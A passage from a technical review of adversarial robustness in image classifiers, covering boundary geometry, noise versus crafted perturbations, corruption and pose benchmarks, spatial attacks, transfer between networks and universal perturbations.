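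"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving each pixel by a quarter of its range, in the direction that increased the classifier's loss, raised the error rate to 99%. A linear classifier has a single flat boundary, so isolated pockets of wrong answers can't explain these errors. The paper argues that deep networks behave similarly because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train. It also tracks a deep network's output along a single attack direction as the perturbation size $\epsilon$ increases, and the wrong label persists over a wide range of $\epsilon$. This counts against comparing adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which are found near every point but almost never hit at random. The wrong answers near an image fill a broad region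 beyond a boundary that random noise seldom reaches.

The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still presents this calculation as the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents. It also connects the attack to the distance between an input and the decision boundary. For a linear classifier under an L-infinity limit, this distance is $|f(x)|/\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Many tiny weights can add up to a large $\|w\|_1$, which makes the distance short.

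The linear account explains why an aligned change shifts $w\cdot x$ about $\sqrt{d}$ times as much as a random change of the same size, but it does not by itself explain why the boundary is close. The effect of the attack grows with $d$, but $w\cdot x$ is also a sum over all the pixels and can grow just as fast. That is why Tanay and Griffin could enlarge the MNIST digits without making their classifier more fragile. The size of the aligned change needed to cross the boundary depends on where training has put the boundary.

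### Curved boundaries and partly random noise

Deep networks have curved boundaries, and curvature matters more for noise than for an attack because noise moves the image much further. Suppose the boundary is part of a large sphere of radius $R$ that bends around the image. A sideways step of length $L$ brings the image closer to the boundary by about $L^2/2R$. Noise of length 5.5 is almost all sideways movement, so with $R = 31$ it would use up a margin of 0.5 even if no part of it pointed toward the boundary. Since $L^2$ is about $s^2d$, this loss grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

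Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how flat a boundary must be for the square-root rule to hold. They also studied a mixture of noise and attack, which they call semi-random noise. Chance picks a subspace with $m$ dimensions, and the attacker then finds the smallest change within it that alters the label. With $m = 1$ the attacker can only move back and forth along one random line, and with $m = d$ the attack is unrestricted. A random subspace captures on average a share $m/d$ of the squared length of $u$. For a flat boundary, the attacker therefore has to go a distance of about

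$$r\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}.$$

An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as large as an unrestricted attacker does. An attacker limited to a single random line needs a change on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ times as large, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, though this factor varies a good deal from line to line. On half of all lines, the boundary is more than $1.48\,r\sqrt{d}$ away, where $r$ is the distance to the boundary in the closest direction.

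For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature $\kappa$ through the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, at its most sharply bent point. If that ball has radius $q$, then $\kappa = 1/q$. They prove that the square-root rule survives, up to constant factors, as long as

$$\kappa\, r \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

where $\zeta$ is at least 1 and approaches 1 for large $m$. The condition applies to the boundary between each pair of nearby classes, so sharp corners where three classes meet do not violate it. It is still demanding. For a single random line and 3,072 dimensions, the ball would need a radius of more than 15,000 times $r$. The condition is sufficient, so the rule may hold for boundaries that fail it.

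Experiments suggest that the smallest change that fools a network within a random subspace is often about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the smallest unrestricted one, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $m$ is the number in the subspace. The experiments tested LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet. They used 1,000 images per network and random subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of all dimensions. On average, the ratio between the two changes was 1.00 to 1.10 times $\sqrt{d/m}$. Two-dimensional slices through the networks' input space also showed nearly flat decision boundaries away from the corners.

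The averages only cover searches in at least a hundredth of the dimensions, so they support the rule less directly for pure noise. For that case, Fawzi and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a cauliflower until VGG-F labeled it "artichoke". Random noise had to be plainly visible to do this, as expected when $\sqrt{d}$ is nearly 400. A search in ten random dimensions found a much smaller perturbation that worked. In another test, they restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at various positions and sizes. These patterns spanned about one in 228 of the dimensions, and a mixture of them too faint to notice changed the label to "pineapple".

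*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), includes slices near the same image in which the decision boundary is sharply curved and others in which it is nearly straight. In slices along random directions, the boundary is usually far from the image. The square-root rule is best read as an average over directions, and particular directions can deviate from it greatly.

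### Noise leaves the data manifold too

Isotropic noise moves images out of the region covered by the training data, contrary to the coverage explanation's claim about natural variation. Suppose that natural images near $x$ vary in 20 independent ways. These 20 directions span the tangent space, the flat approximation to the data manifold at $x$. Isotropic noise spreads its energy (its squared length) equally over all 3,072 input dimensions, so only 20/3,072, or 0.65%, falls in the tangent space. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise moves the image about 0.45 along the manifold and 5.52 away from it.

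The linear classifier with 3,052 spare directions shows how little leaving the data manifold matters. With random leftover weights, its shortest attack was 0.89 long and lay almost entirely in those directions. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the image more than six times as far in the same directions, yet it changes the label less than once in $10^{18}$ draws. Both changes move the image off the data manifold, but all of the attack's off-manifold movement is along the leftover weight vector, while the noise is spread over all 3,052 directions and hardly moves the image along that vector.

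So noise is harmless because it barely moves an image along the few sensitive directions, not because the noisy image stays within the region that training covered. Networks tolerate noise far stronger than an ordinary camera produces, so their tolerance can't come only from the camera noise in training photographs, which covers just a thin layer around the manifold. Weather, blur and changes of pose need separate treatment because they have structure and can line up with sensitive directions.

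The coverage explanation is better supported for inputs far from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an MNIST network 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise. For 98.35% of them, it assigned some digit a probability above one half, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A CIFAR-10 network behaved similarly, and about half of its confident answers were "frog". Training had clearly not taught the networks to respond sensibly to such inputs. A photograph of a cat keeps its label when noise is added because the network's outputs change slowly in most directions away from the original image.

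"Few" sensitive directions can still mean dozens. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measures the distance to the boundary along a series of perpendicular directions, starting with the one in which the boundary is closest. The distance grows smoothly from each direction to the next. For an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations became noticeable only beyond about the fiftieth direction, compared with about the twentieth for a robust network. Even with this many directions, random noise is unlikely to cross a boundary. Fifty flat boundaries, each at distance 0.5, would raise the crossing probability in the CIFAR-10 example to at most one in 70,000. *CCAR* (2026), which proposes a training method, uses the same geometry to argue that noise becomes less likely to align with any particular subspace as the dimension grows.

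After this correction, the coverage explanation can still help explain why $r$ is small, because weights that the data leave undetermined, or determine only slowly, can bring the boundary close to the images. Noise tolerance follows from the number of dimensions once the boundary is reasonably flat, so the data aren't needed to explain it.

### Predicting attacks from errors in noise

The formula for a flat boundary also works in reverse. If noise of standard deviation $s$ causes errors at a rate $\mu$, the boundary must be at distance

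$$r = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used a network's error rate in noise to estimate the distance to its nearest error, then asked whether adversarial examples are any closer. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, an error rate of 1% puts the boundary 0.23 from the original image. On CIFAR-10, that noise typically moves an image by 5.54, so a network that is right on 99% of noisy copies still has an error more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

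Noise is a poor test of robustness because the error rate falls steeply as the decision boundary gets farther from the image. Moving the boundary from a distance of 0.23 to 0.5 reduces the error rate from one in a hundred to one in 3.5 million. If a network labelled 10,000 noisy copies of an image without a mistake, that would be good evidence only that the boundary is at least about 0.34 away, assuming the boundary is flat.

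Ford and colleagues tested the prediction for a flat boundary on CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training, training on noisy images and adversarial training, and on ImageNet networks with and without noisy training images. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used an iterative gradient attack to search for the nearest error. Most of the results lay close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted. On this evidence, explaining why adversarial examples are so close does not require strange pockets in the decision regions.

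Individual images can depart from the average. The model classified 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda picture as "miniature poodle". The formula gave a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack free to pick any wrong label reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The error rate for one wrong label doesn't measure how close the boundaries with other labels are, and they may be much closer.

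Ford and colleagues also give a theorem that holds for regions of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if noise around an image causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary keeps the noisy copies as far from errors as the error rate allows. The networks they tested were already close to this limit, so moving errors further from noisy images would require reducing the error rate in noise.

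The theorem concerns the noisy copies, though, and the original puzzle is about the clean image. Suppose that a classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would again cause errors about 1% of the time, and a typical noisy copy would be only about 0.16 from the nearest error, while the clean image would be 5.71 away. The mathematics allows such a classifier. Experiments on trained networks show that errors in fact lie roughly as close to clean images as they would with a flat boundary.

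### Stability that hides a nearby boundary

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call the combination of noise tolerance and vulnerability to attack the "paradox of apparent stability". They fix the length of the noise rather than its strength per coordinate. If the noise is spread uniformly through a ball of radius $L$ around the image, and a flat boundary lies at distance $r$, the chance of crossing is at most

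$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{r^2}{L^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

This falls exponentially as $d$ grows. The earlier formula contained no $d$ because the noise there grew longer with each added dimension. Here its length is fixed, so each added dimension leaves less of it along the direction that matters.

Their simplest model has two classes, each filling a ball of radius 1, with a flat boundary halfway between the two centres. The centres are close together, so the balls overlap heavily, but in high dimensions nearly all the points in a ball lie close to its equator, whichever direction the equator faces. If the points are spread evenly through the balls in 3,072 dimensions and each centre is 0.05 from the boundary, the classifier labels at least 98.9% of them correctly. Most points are still within about 0.1 of the boundary, but random perturbations of moderate length almost never move them across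 it.

The data in this model vary in every direction, and its classifier is the best possible one for evenly filled balls. High accuracy, tolerance of noise and vulnerability to small attacks can therefore occur together without the gaps in coverage that the coverage explanation relies on. However, the model assumes that the classes are close to each other. CIFAR-10 images of different classes are well separated, so the model cannot explain why a network trained on them puts its boundary so near them.

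The paradox disappears in a variant where the half-balls touch along their flat faces. A typical point is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ from the boundary, and noise of fixed length $L$ moves it a similar distance toward or away from the boundary, so the chance of crossing no longer vanishes as the dimension grows. Noise fails to reveal a nearby boundary only if the distance to it is large compared with $L/\sqrt{d}$. In 3,072 dimensions, a margin can meet that condition and still be far too small to stop an attacker.

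Sutton and colleagues then tested real images. They split CIFAR-10, the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST and a set of German traffic signs into two-class problems, and trained a separate network for each. They also used two ready-made ImageNet networks. They moved each correctly labelled image along the gradient until its label changed, and took the distance moved as the attack size. Then they tried 2,000 random perturbations of the image, with lengths up to 2, 5 or 10 times that size. The noise columns below give the share of attackable test images whose label changed in at least one of the 2,000 draws. The first three rows show medians over several pairs of classes.

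| Images | Input dimension | Attack succeeds | Noise, up to 2 times | Noise, up to 5 times | Noise, up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

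Random noise twice the size of a successful attack almost never changed a network's prediction, even with 2,000 tries. When the noise was ten times the attack size, predictions were hardest to change in the ImageNet networks, which have by far the largest input dimension. Both results fit the theory.

The exact percentages fit the flat-boundary formula less well. On CIFAR-10, 2,000 random draws at ten times the attack size changed the label of 40.6% of images, while the formula predicts about one in 33,000 at the measured boundary distance. Part of the gap probably comes from the attack, which followed a single gradient direction and so overestimated the distance to the boundary. At about 0.6 of the measured distance, an image would have an even chance of failing. On Fashion-MNIST, the formula predicts that nearly every attackable image should fail at ten times the attack size, but only 57.4%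 did. A shorter true distance would make that mismatch worse, so many of those boundaries probably curve away from the images. The formula gives the right direction and rough scale of the asymmetry, but it doesn't reliably predict a particular network's failure rate.

### How linear the networks really are

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) claims to have falsified the central assumption of the linear account. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into many regions and the output within each region is exactly a linear function of the input plus a constant. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm takes a straight line between two inputs and finds every point where the network switches from one linear piece to another.

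They applied it to lines from test images to their adversarial versions, made with the fast gradient sign method. The lines contained many switches, so the images and their adversarial versions did not share one linear piece. The attack lines also tended to cross more pieces than random lines of the same length. In one comparison for ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio of attack to random crossings was 1.36, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

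A linear approximation would still be good if a network's many pieces had almost the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the later pieces and found an average discrepancy of over 250%. This rules out the strict version of the linear account, in which the network is close to a single linear function between an image and its adversarial example.

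A weaker version of the claim still holds, which is that the gradient at the image can predict the output poorly and still carry useful information about the route to the boundary. The change in output along a line depends only on the gradient's component along that line. Suppose the gradient is $(1, 0)$ at the image and $(1, 2.5)$ further on. The discrepancy is 250%, yet a step in the first direction changes the output at the same rate at both points. With thousands of dimensions, gradients can differ in many directions perpendicular to the line. One-step attacks also succeed in practice, so the gradient at the image must carry some information about the route.

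The argument about noise depends even less on linearity, because it concerns the shape of the boundary and not how the output varies on the way there. If a classifier computes a very uneven but steadily rising function of $w\cdot x$, its boundary is still flat, and the formula $\Phi(-r/s)$ applies exactly. The objection about linearity therefore does not undermine the semi-random measurements of Fawzi and colleagues or the match that Ford and colleagues found between errors in noise and nearby errors.

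The claim that networks are fragile because they are too linear has weaker support. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance, so the more robust networks were more linear. Steepness is a more likely cause. A network whose output hardly changes around an image is nearly linear there and hard to attack, while a steep network is easy to attack whether or not its slope is constant. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer pieces contributes to robustness or results from it.

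## How far robustness to natural variation extends

The geometry that makes isotropic noise harmless does not protect networks against fog, blur or changes of pose, because these have regular patterns that can line up with directions to which the network is sensitive. The claim that deep networks withstand natural variation therefore needs separate evidence, and that evidence differs a lot between kinds of variation.

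### How the benchmarks work

The best-known test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage such as JPEG compression to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. A network trained on clean pictures then has to label the results. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. The usual score, mean corruption error, compares a network $f$ with a baseline network $f_0$:

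$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{s} E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_{s} E_{k,s}(f_0)},$$

where $E_{k,s}$ is the error rate under corruption $k$ at severity $s$, and $K$ is the number of corruptions. Researchers usually multiply it by 100, so a score of 64 means that the network makes 64% as many errors as the baseline, averaged over the corruptions.

Other benchmarks use images without artificial damage. ImageNet-A collects photographs of familiar objects in scenes odd enough to fool most classifiers of its time. ObjectNet varies the viewpoint and background, and ImageNet-R uses paintings, sculptures and other renditions. ImageNetV2 simply repeats ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as possible, and networks still scored worse on the new pictures.

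Li, Klein and colleagues argue in *LAION-C* (2025) that ImageNet-C no longer measures how networks handle unfamiliar corruptions. Many networks now train on hundreds of millions of web images, and blur, noise and poor compression are common in such images. Li and colleagues easily found matches for ImageNet-C's corruptions in one of these training collections. A good score may now mean only that the network was trained on similar corruptions.

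### Results for current models

To get round this, Li and colleagues designed six distortions too artificial to be common on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of unrelated photographs, and another brightens and darkens alternate squares in a chessboard pattern. The task is to pick one of 16 categories, so guessing gives 6.25%. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet alone, scored 19.9%, although it labels 81.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. The best model scored 67.5%, the best human observer 55.2%, and the average observer 47.0%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%.

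People saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds, and the designers set the hardest level so that either people or a reference network could only guess. The scores are therefore useful for comparing observers but are a poor guide to error rates in daily use. The models may also have outscored people partly by using the background. In one distortion, small stickers hide about 92% of the object at the hardest level, and some models still identified it.

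*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open vision-language models (4 to 30 billion parameters), which answer written questions about pictures. It applied 42 corruptions to the pictures at three severities each, plus seven on-or-off changes such as flips, for a total of 133 settings. On MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on the picture, the nine models in the main comparison answered 85% to 91% correctly with clean pictures and a little over 40% with no picture. Each model's accuracy fell by an average of only about 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points across the 133 settings.

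A few losses were much larger than that average. Each model lost 26 to 34 points in its worst setting, and the most damaging changes were strong upsampling (a resizing operation) and elastic distortion, which bends the picture locally. How bad a picture looks is a poor guide to the damage. Mild glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered them by 1.6. Turning the picture upside down lowered them by 10.3 points, more than all but three of the corruptions at full strength, though a flip also changes the correct answer to some questions about position. Saxena and colleagues suspect the cause is how these models cut a picture into small patches. Bending or resampling scrambles the contents of a patch, whereas darkening leaves its layout intact.

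Accuracy on clean pictures does not reliably predict robustness. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions on which the two were only weakly correlated. Accuracy on corrupted pictures can also mislead. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on pictures selected because corruption affected the answers. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy through unstable switches from wrong answers to right ones, but it also made the models' confidence a worse guide to correctness.

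### Unusual poses

Corruption benchmarks alter photographs taken from ordinary viewpoints. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) varied the object's pose instead. They rendered 3D models of 30 objects that a self-driving car might meet, such as school buses and traffic lights, and tested Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, on the images. They set each pose using three rotation angles and three position coordinates. In ordinary views the network was right 83% of the time, slightly more often than on real photographs, so the rendering itself did not reduce its accuracy. For random poses, its accuracy on the median object was only 3.09%.

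That figure exaggerates the practical danger. Random poses include buses standing on their noses and buses far from the camera, and the correct answers clustered among the closer ones. The network's sensitivity to small changes is more worrying. Rotating an object 8 to 10 degrees about a single axis from a correctly labelled pose could cause an error. Other networks failed on the same poses. AlexNet, an older classifier, misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified. Chance may explain much of this overlap, because two networks that each fail on 97% of poses would share nearly all their errors even if they failed independently.

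More recent networks handle unusual poses better, but in 2024 they still trailed people. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) reports a test of five networks chosen for their strong record on such poses. With the objects upright, four networks labelled all 51 correctly and the fifth missed one, while people scored 98.0%. With the objects in unusual poses, people with unlimited viewing time clearly outperformed the networks.

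### Small rotations and shifts

Choosing just three numbers is enough to produce a worst case: a rotation angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size horizontally and vertically. They tested each picture with one random combination, the worst of ten random combinations, and the worst of a full grid of 775 combinations (five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles). The table gives the percentage of pictures that the networks still labelled correctly.

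| Images and training | Unchanged | One random | Worst of ten | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, with random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 90.9 | 79.9 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, with random rotations and shifts | 66.0 | 68.6 | 50.6 | 32.9 |

The grid search still reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% when the images were placed on a larger black canvas so that nothing was cut off. Parts of the object leaving the frame therefore do not explain the losses. Adversarial training against small pixel changes helped little on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under the grid search was 6.0%. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy under the grid search from 26.0% to 1.2%.

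High dimension is therefore not necessary for a worst case to exist. It matters more for how hard the worst case is to find at random. By the square-root rule for flat boundaries, a random change to a CIFAR-10 image's pixels has to be about 55 times as long as a well-chosen one to cross the boundary, but with three parameters the factor is only 1.7. Random guessing should therefore find bad rotations quickly, and ten random tries did cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 20.1%. Gradient search, the attacker's best tool for changing pixels, was less effective over the same three parameters and left accuracy at 62.7%. The error rises and falls many times as the picture turns, so the search gets stuck on minor peaks.

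A slight rotation looks harmless to a person, but it changes many pixels by large amounts, so its L2 size can be far greater than that of a crafted pixel attack. These experiments show that networks make errors on images that people judge to be close to ordinary pictures, but they do not explain errors at an L-infinity distance of 8/255.

### Why natural variation is usually easier

Changing an object's pose moves its picture along a curved surface with six dimensions, however many pixels the picture has. Training can cover a space with so few dimensions. At the resolution of the grid search, 775 views cover every allowed rotation and shift of one picture, whereas five values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would give about $10^{2147}$ pictures. But a training set can still miss parts of a six-dimensional space. Ten values for each pose parameter make a million views per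 object, and people rarely photograph some of them, such as a school bus from below.

Ordinary photographs already cover much of the common variation because they differ in lighting, distance and angle. Designers add more through augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures, most often by flipping and cropping them. Random crops shift the object within the frame, which partly explains why the networks tested by Engstrom and colleagues tolerated shifts. When the networks were trained without random crops, accuracy under the worst shift, with no rotation, fell from 66% to 46% on CIFAR-10 and from 60% to 45% on ImageNet.

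Natural variation also does not depend on the network's weights. Fog changes an image in the same way whichever network processes it, so any match between that change and a direction the network is sensitive to is coincidental.

### Gains against one corruption can be losses against another

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) studied which corruptions a given kind of training protects against. They used Fourier analysis, which represents a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Natural photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Random noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so it obscures fine detail first. Blur also removes fine detail, while fog and loss of contrast mainly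 affect the low frequencies.

They compared four ways of training a CIFAR-10 network. One added Gaussian noise to the training images, and another used adversarial training. A third used AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations, from which they removed the brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark tests those. Every column of the table except the last gives accuracy in per cent. Shot noise is the grain in a photograph taken in poor light.

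| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast | All corruptions | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96 | 68 | 57 | 90 | 82 | 77 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 94 | 92 | 80 | 72 | 57 | 83 | 98 |
| Adversarial | 87 | 83 | 80 | 73 | 77 | 81 | 108 |
| AutoAugment | 97 | 78 | 76 | 95 | 95 | 86 | 64 |

Training on noise made the network rely on coarse layout instead of fine detail. This helps against grain and blur but hurts when fog obscures the layout. Average accuracy rose by six points, but the mean corruption error barely changed because the error rate in fog nearly tripled, from 10% to 28%.

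To test this explanation, Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to the pictures. The standard CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The networks trained on noise or on crafted perturbations withstood high frequencies much better than the standard network did, but the lowest ones somewhat worse. On ImageNet, some single waves with a typical change of 0.07 per colour value reduced a standard network's accuracy to below 30%. A regular pattern can therefore greatly reduce accuracy even if it is made without using the gradient.

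Frequency is only part of the explanation, because training on artificial noise with the same frequency profile as fog did not protect a network against fog when Yin and colleagues tried it. Accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, but that it needs the low ones because they carry most of the information in photographs.

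A change that makes a network more robust to natural corruption can make it less robust to attack. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, trained networks whose internal units responded less exclusively to single classes. On a small version of ImageNet, accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 13.5% to 17%, but resistance to gradient attacks fell. In the early layers, crafted perturbations disturbed the network's activity along more independent directions than natural corruptions did.

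### How much natural robustness comes from coverage

The most direct evidence comes from training a network on the kinds of examples it lacked. Li and colleagues took a large network that averaged 57% accuracy on their six artificial distortions and trained it further on ImageNet pictures distorted in the same ways. Its average rose to 88%, and its accuracy on mosaics rose from 45% to 81%, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The improvement shows that the distorted pictures contained enough information for the network to classify many more of them correctly. Li and colleagues warn that the retrained network probably relies on cues that people would not use, so the gain may not carry over to other distortions.

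Training on similar corruptions can also help a network handle one it was not trained on. For each of 13 CIFAR-10 corruptions, Yin and colleagues trained on all the others and tested on the one left out. Accuracy was higher than with standard training in 12 cases. It rose from 54% to 90% for impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the picture, but by less than one percentage point for fog. The benefit can be narrow for poses too. When Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified poses of their 30 objects to the training data, the network did not generalise well to other objects of the same classes.

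Training data coverage does not explain all of this robustness. The network that scored 57% had probably never been trained on the artificial distortions, yet it did nine times better than guessing. Tolerance of isotropic noise requires only a reasonably flat decision boundary. But the coverage explanation assumes that natural variation stays within what the training data covers. That is true only of the variation that training happens to include, and networks can fail on other natural variation without any attacker.

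Even when training densely covers a three-parameter space, a search can still find views that the network misclassifies. Training the ImageNet network on fresh random rotations and shifts throughout raised its accuracy on random views from 63.4% to 68.6%, but its accuracy under the grid search was still only 32.9%. Engstrom and colleagues raised that figure to 52.8%, with no loss of accuracy on unchanged pictures, by training on the worst of ten random views each time. Coverage provides much of a network's robustness to chance variation, but robustness to a search for the worst view also depends on whether training includes the views on which the network does worst.

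## How large the misclassified regions are and where they lie

A search finds errors that random sampling misses. This could be because the errors lie in tiny pockets among correct answers, as Szegedy and colleagues described them in 2013, or because they fill large regions that a random step seldom enters. Pockets that arise from accidents of training should be in different places in different networks, and the pocket near one photograph should be unrelated to the pocket near another. Large regions could easily overlap between networks and lie near many photographs at once.

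### Errors that networks have in common

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, an effect called transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as evidence that adversarial examples do not lie in small, isolated pockets. They made adversarial digits with a deep network and tested a simple linear classifier on them. When both models got a digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer, out of nine possible, 84.6% of the time.

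They also averaged the outputs of twelve networks trained from different random starts. If each network had its own pockets of misclassified inputs, averaging in the other eleven should correct its errors there. An attack on the whole group still made it misclassify 91.1% of digits, and an attack on a single member made the group misclassify 87.9%. These attacks changed each pixel by a quarter of its range, far more than an attack usually needs, so they went well past the nearest decision boundary.

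Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance between different classifiers' boundaries. On MNIST, a deep network's boundary was on average 1.64 away from a digit in the direction of an attack. In the same direction, a second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 away from the first. An attack that overshoots the first boundary by a fifth of the distance will therefore often cross the second. The boundaries were also close together in directions that no attacker chose, such as the line from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

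Attacks do not always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which attacks did not transfer between linear and quadratic classifiers. The overlap between networks' misclassified regions must therefore depend on the data and the kind of classifier. One account attributes this overlap to features that the networks share.

### How many directions lead to an error

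Tramèr and colleagues also counted the separate directions that lead from a digit to an error. They looked for perturbations at right angles to one another, each with an L2 size of at most 5 and each enough to fool the network. A short calculation gives the largest number one can expect. Let $g$ be a unit vector along the gradient, and let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be perpendicular unit vectors that each have a component of at least $\alpha$ along $g$. The squared components of $g$ along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1, so

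$$k\,\alpha^2 \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} (g\cdot r_i)^2 \le 1, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad k \le \frac{1}{\alpha^2}.$$

A step of length $\epsilon$ crosses a flat boundary at distance $r$ only if $\alpha$ is at least $r/\epsilon$, so there can be at most $(\epsilon/r)^2$ mutually perpendicular attacks, rounded down. If $r = 1$ and $\epsilon = 5$, the maximum is 25.

Attacks on a fully connected network succeeded in an average of 44 perpendicular directions per digit, and in over 200 for the most vulnerable digits. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second network. Random perturbations from the space these attacks span fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. Convolutional networks had fewer such directions, about 15 for the network under attack and 2 that transferred. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) extends the calculation to L-infinity limits, with a similar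 trade-off in which an attacker can have $k$ perpendicular patterns of plus and minus steps, but each has only $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the best pattern's overlap with the signs of the gradient.

These results are hard to reconcile with fine pockets, since a random mixture of attacks would seldom land in one. But the figure of 25 measures how far an attack can deviate from the gradient and still work, not the dimension of the misclassified region. The region beyond a flat boundary always has the full 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit. The count also depends on the size limit, which was generous here, at about three times the typical crafted change in the 2013 experiment. Halving the limit would reduce the count from 25 to 6 without any change to the network.

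### One perturbation for most photographs

If the wrong answers near different photographs lie in similar directions, a single perturbation should work on many of them. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) constructed such a perturbation. Their algorithm goes through a set of photographs one by one. If the current perturbation fails to change a photograph's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it, and shrinks the total if it exceeds the size limit.

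"Universal adversarial perturbations" built one perturbation for each of six networks, all from 2016 or earlier, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and tested it on 50,000 others. Each perturbation changed pixel values by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, and this changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation built from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, still changed over 30% of the labels.

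On the network CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with an L2 size of 2,000, about 4% of the size of an average photograph, changed 85% of the labels. Random perturbations of the same size changed 10%. For most photographs, random noise would need a size of about 20,000 to change the label. By the square-root rule, the smallest perturbation tailored to a single photograph would then have a size of about 50. The universal perturbation is therefore roughly forty times as large as a tailored one, but only a tenth as large as the noise needed to change most labels. If the boundaries near different photographs faced unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would be no smaller than noise.

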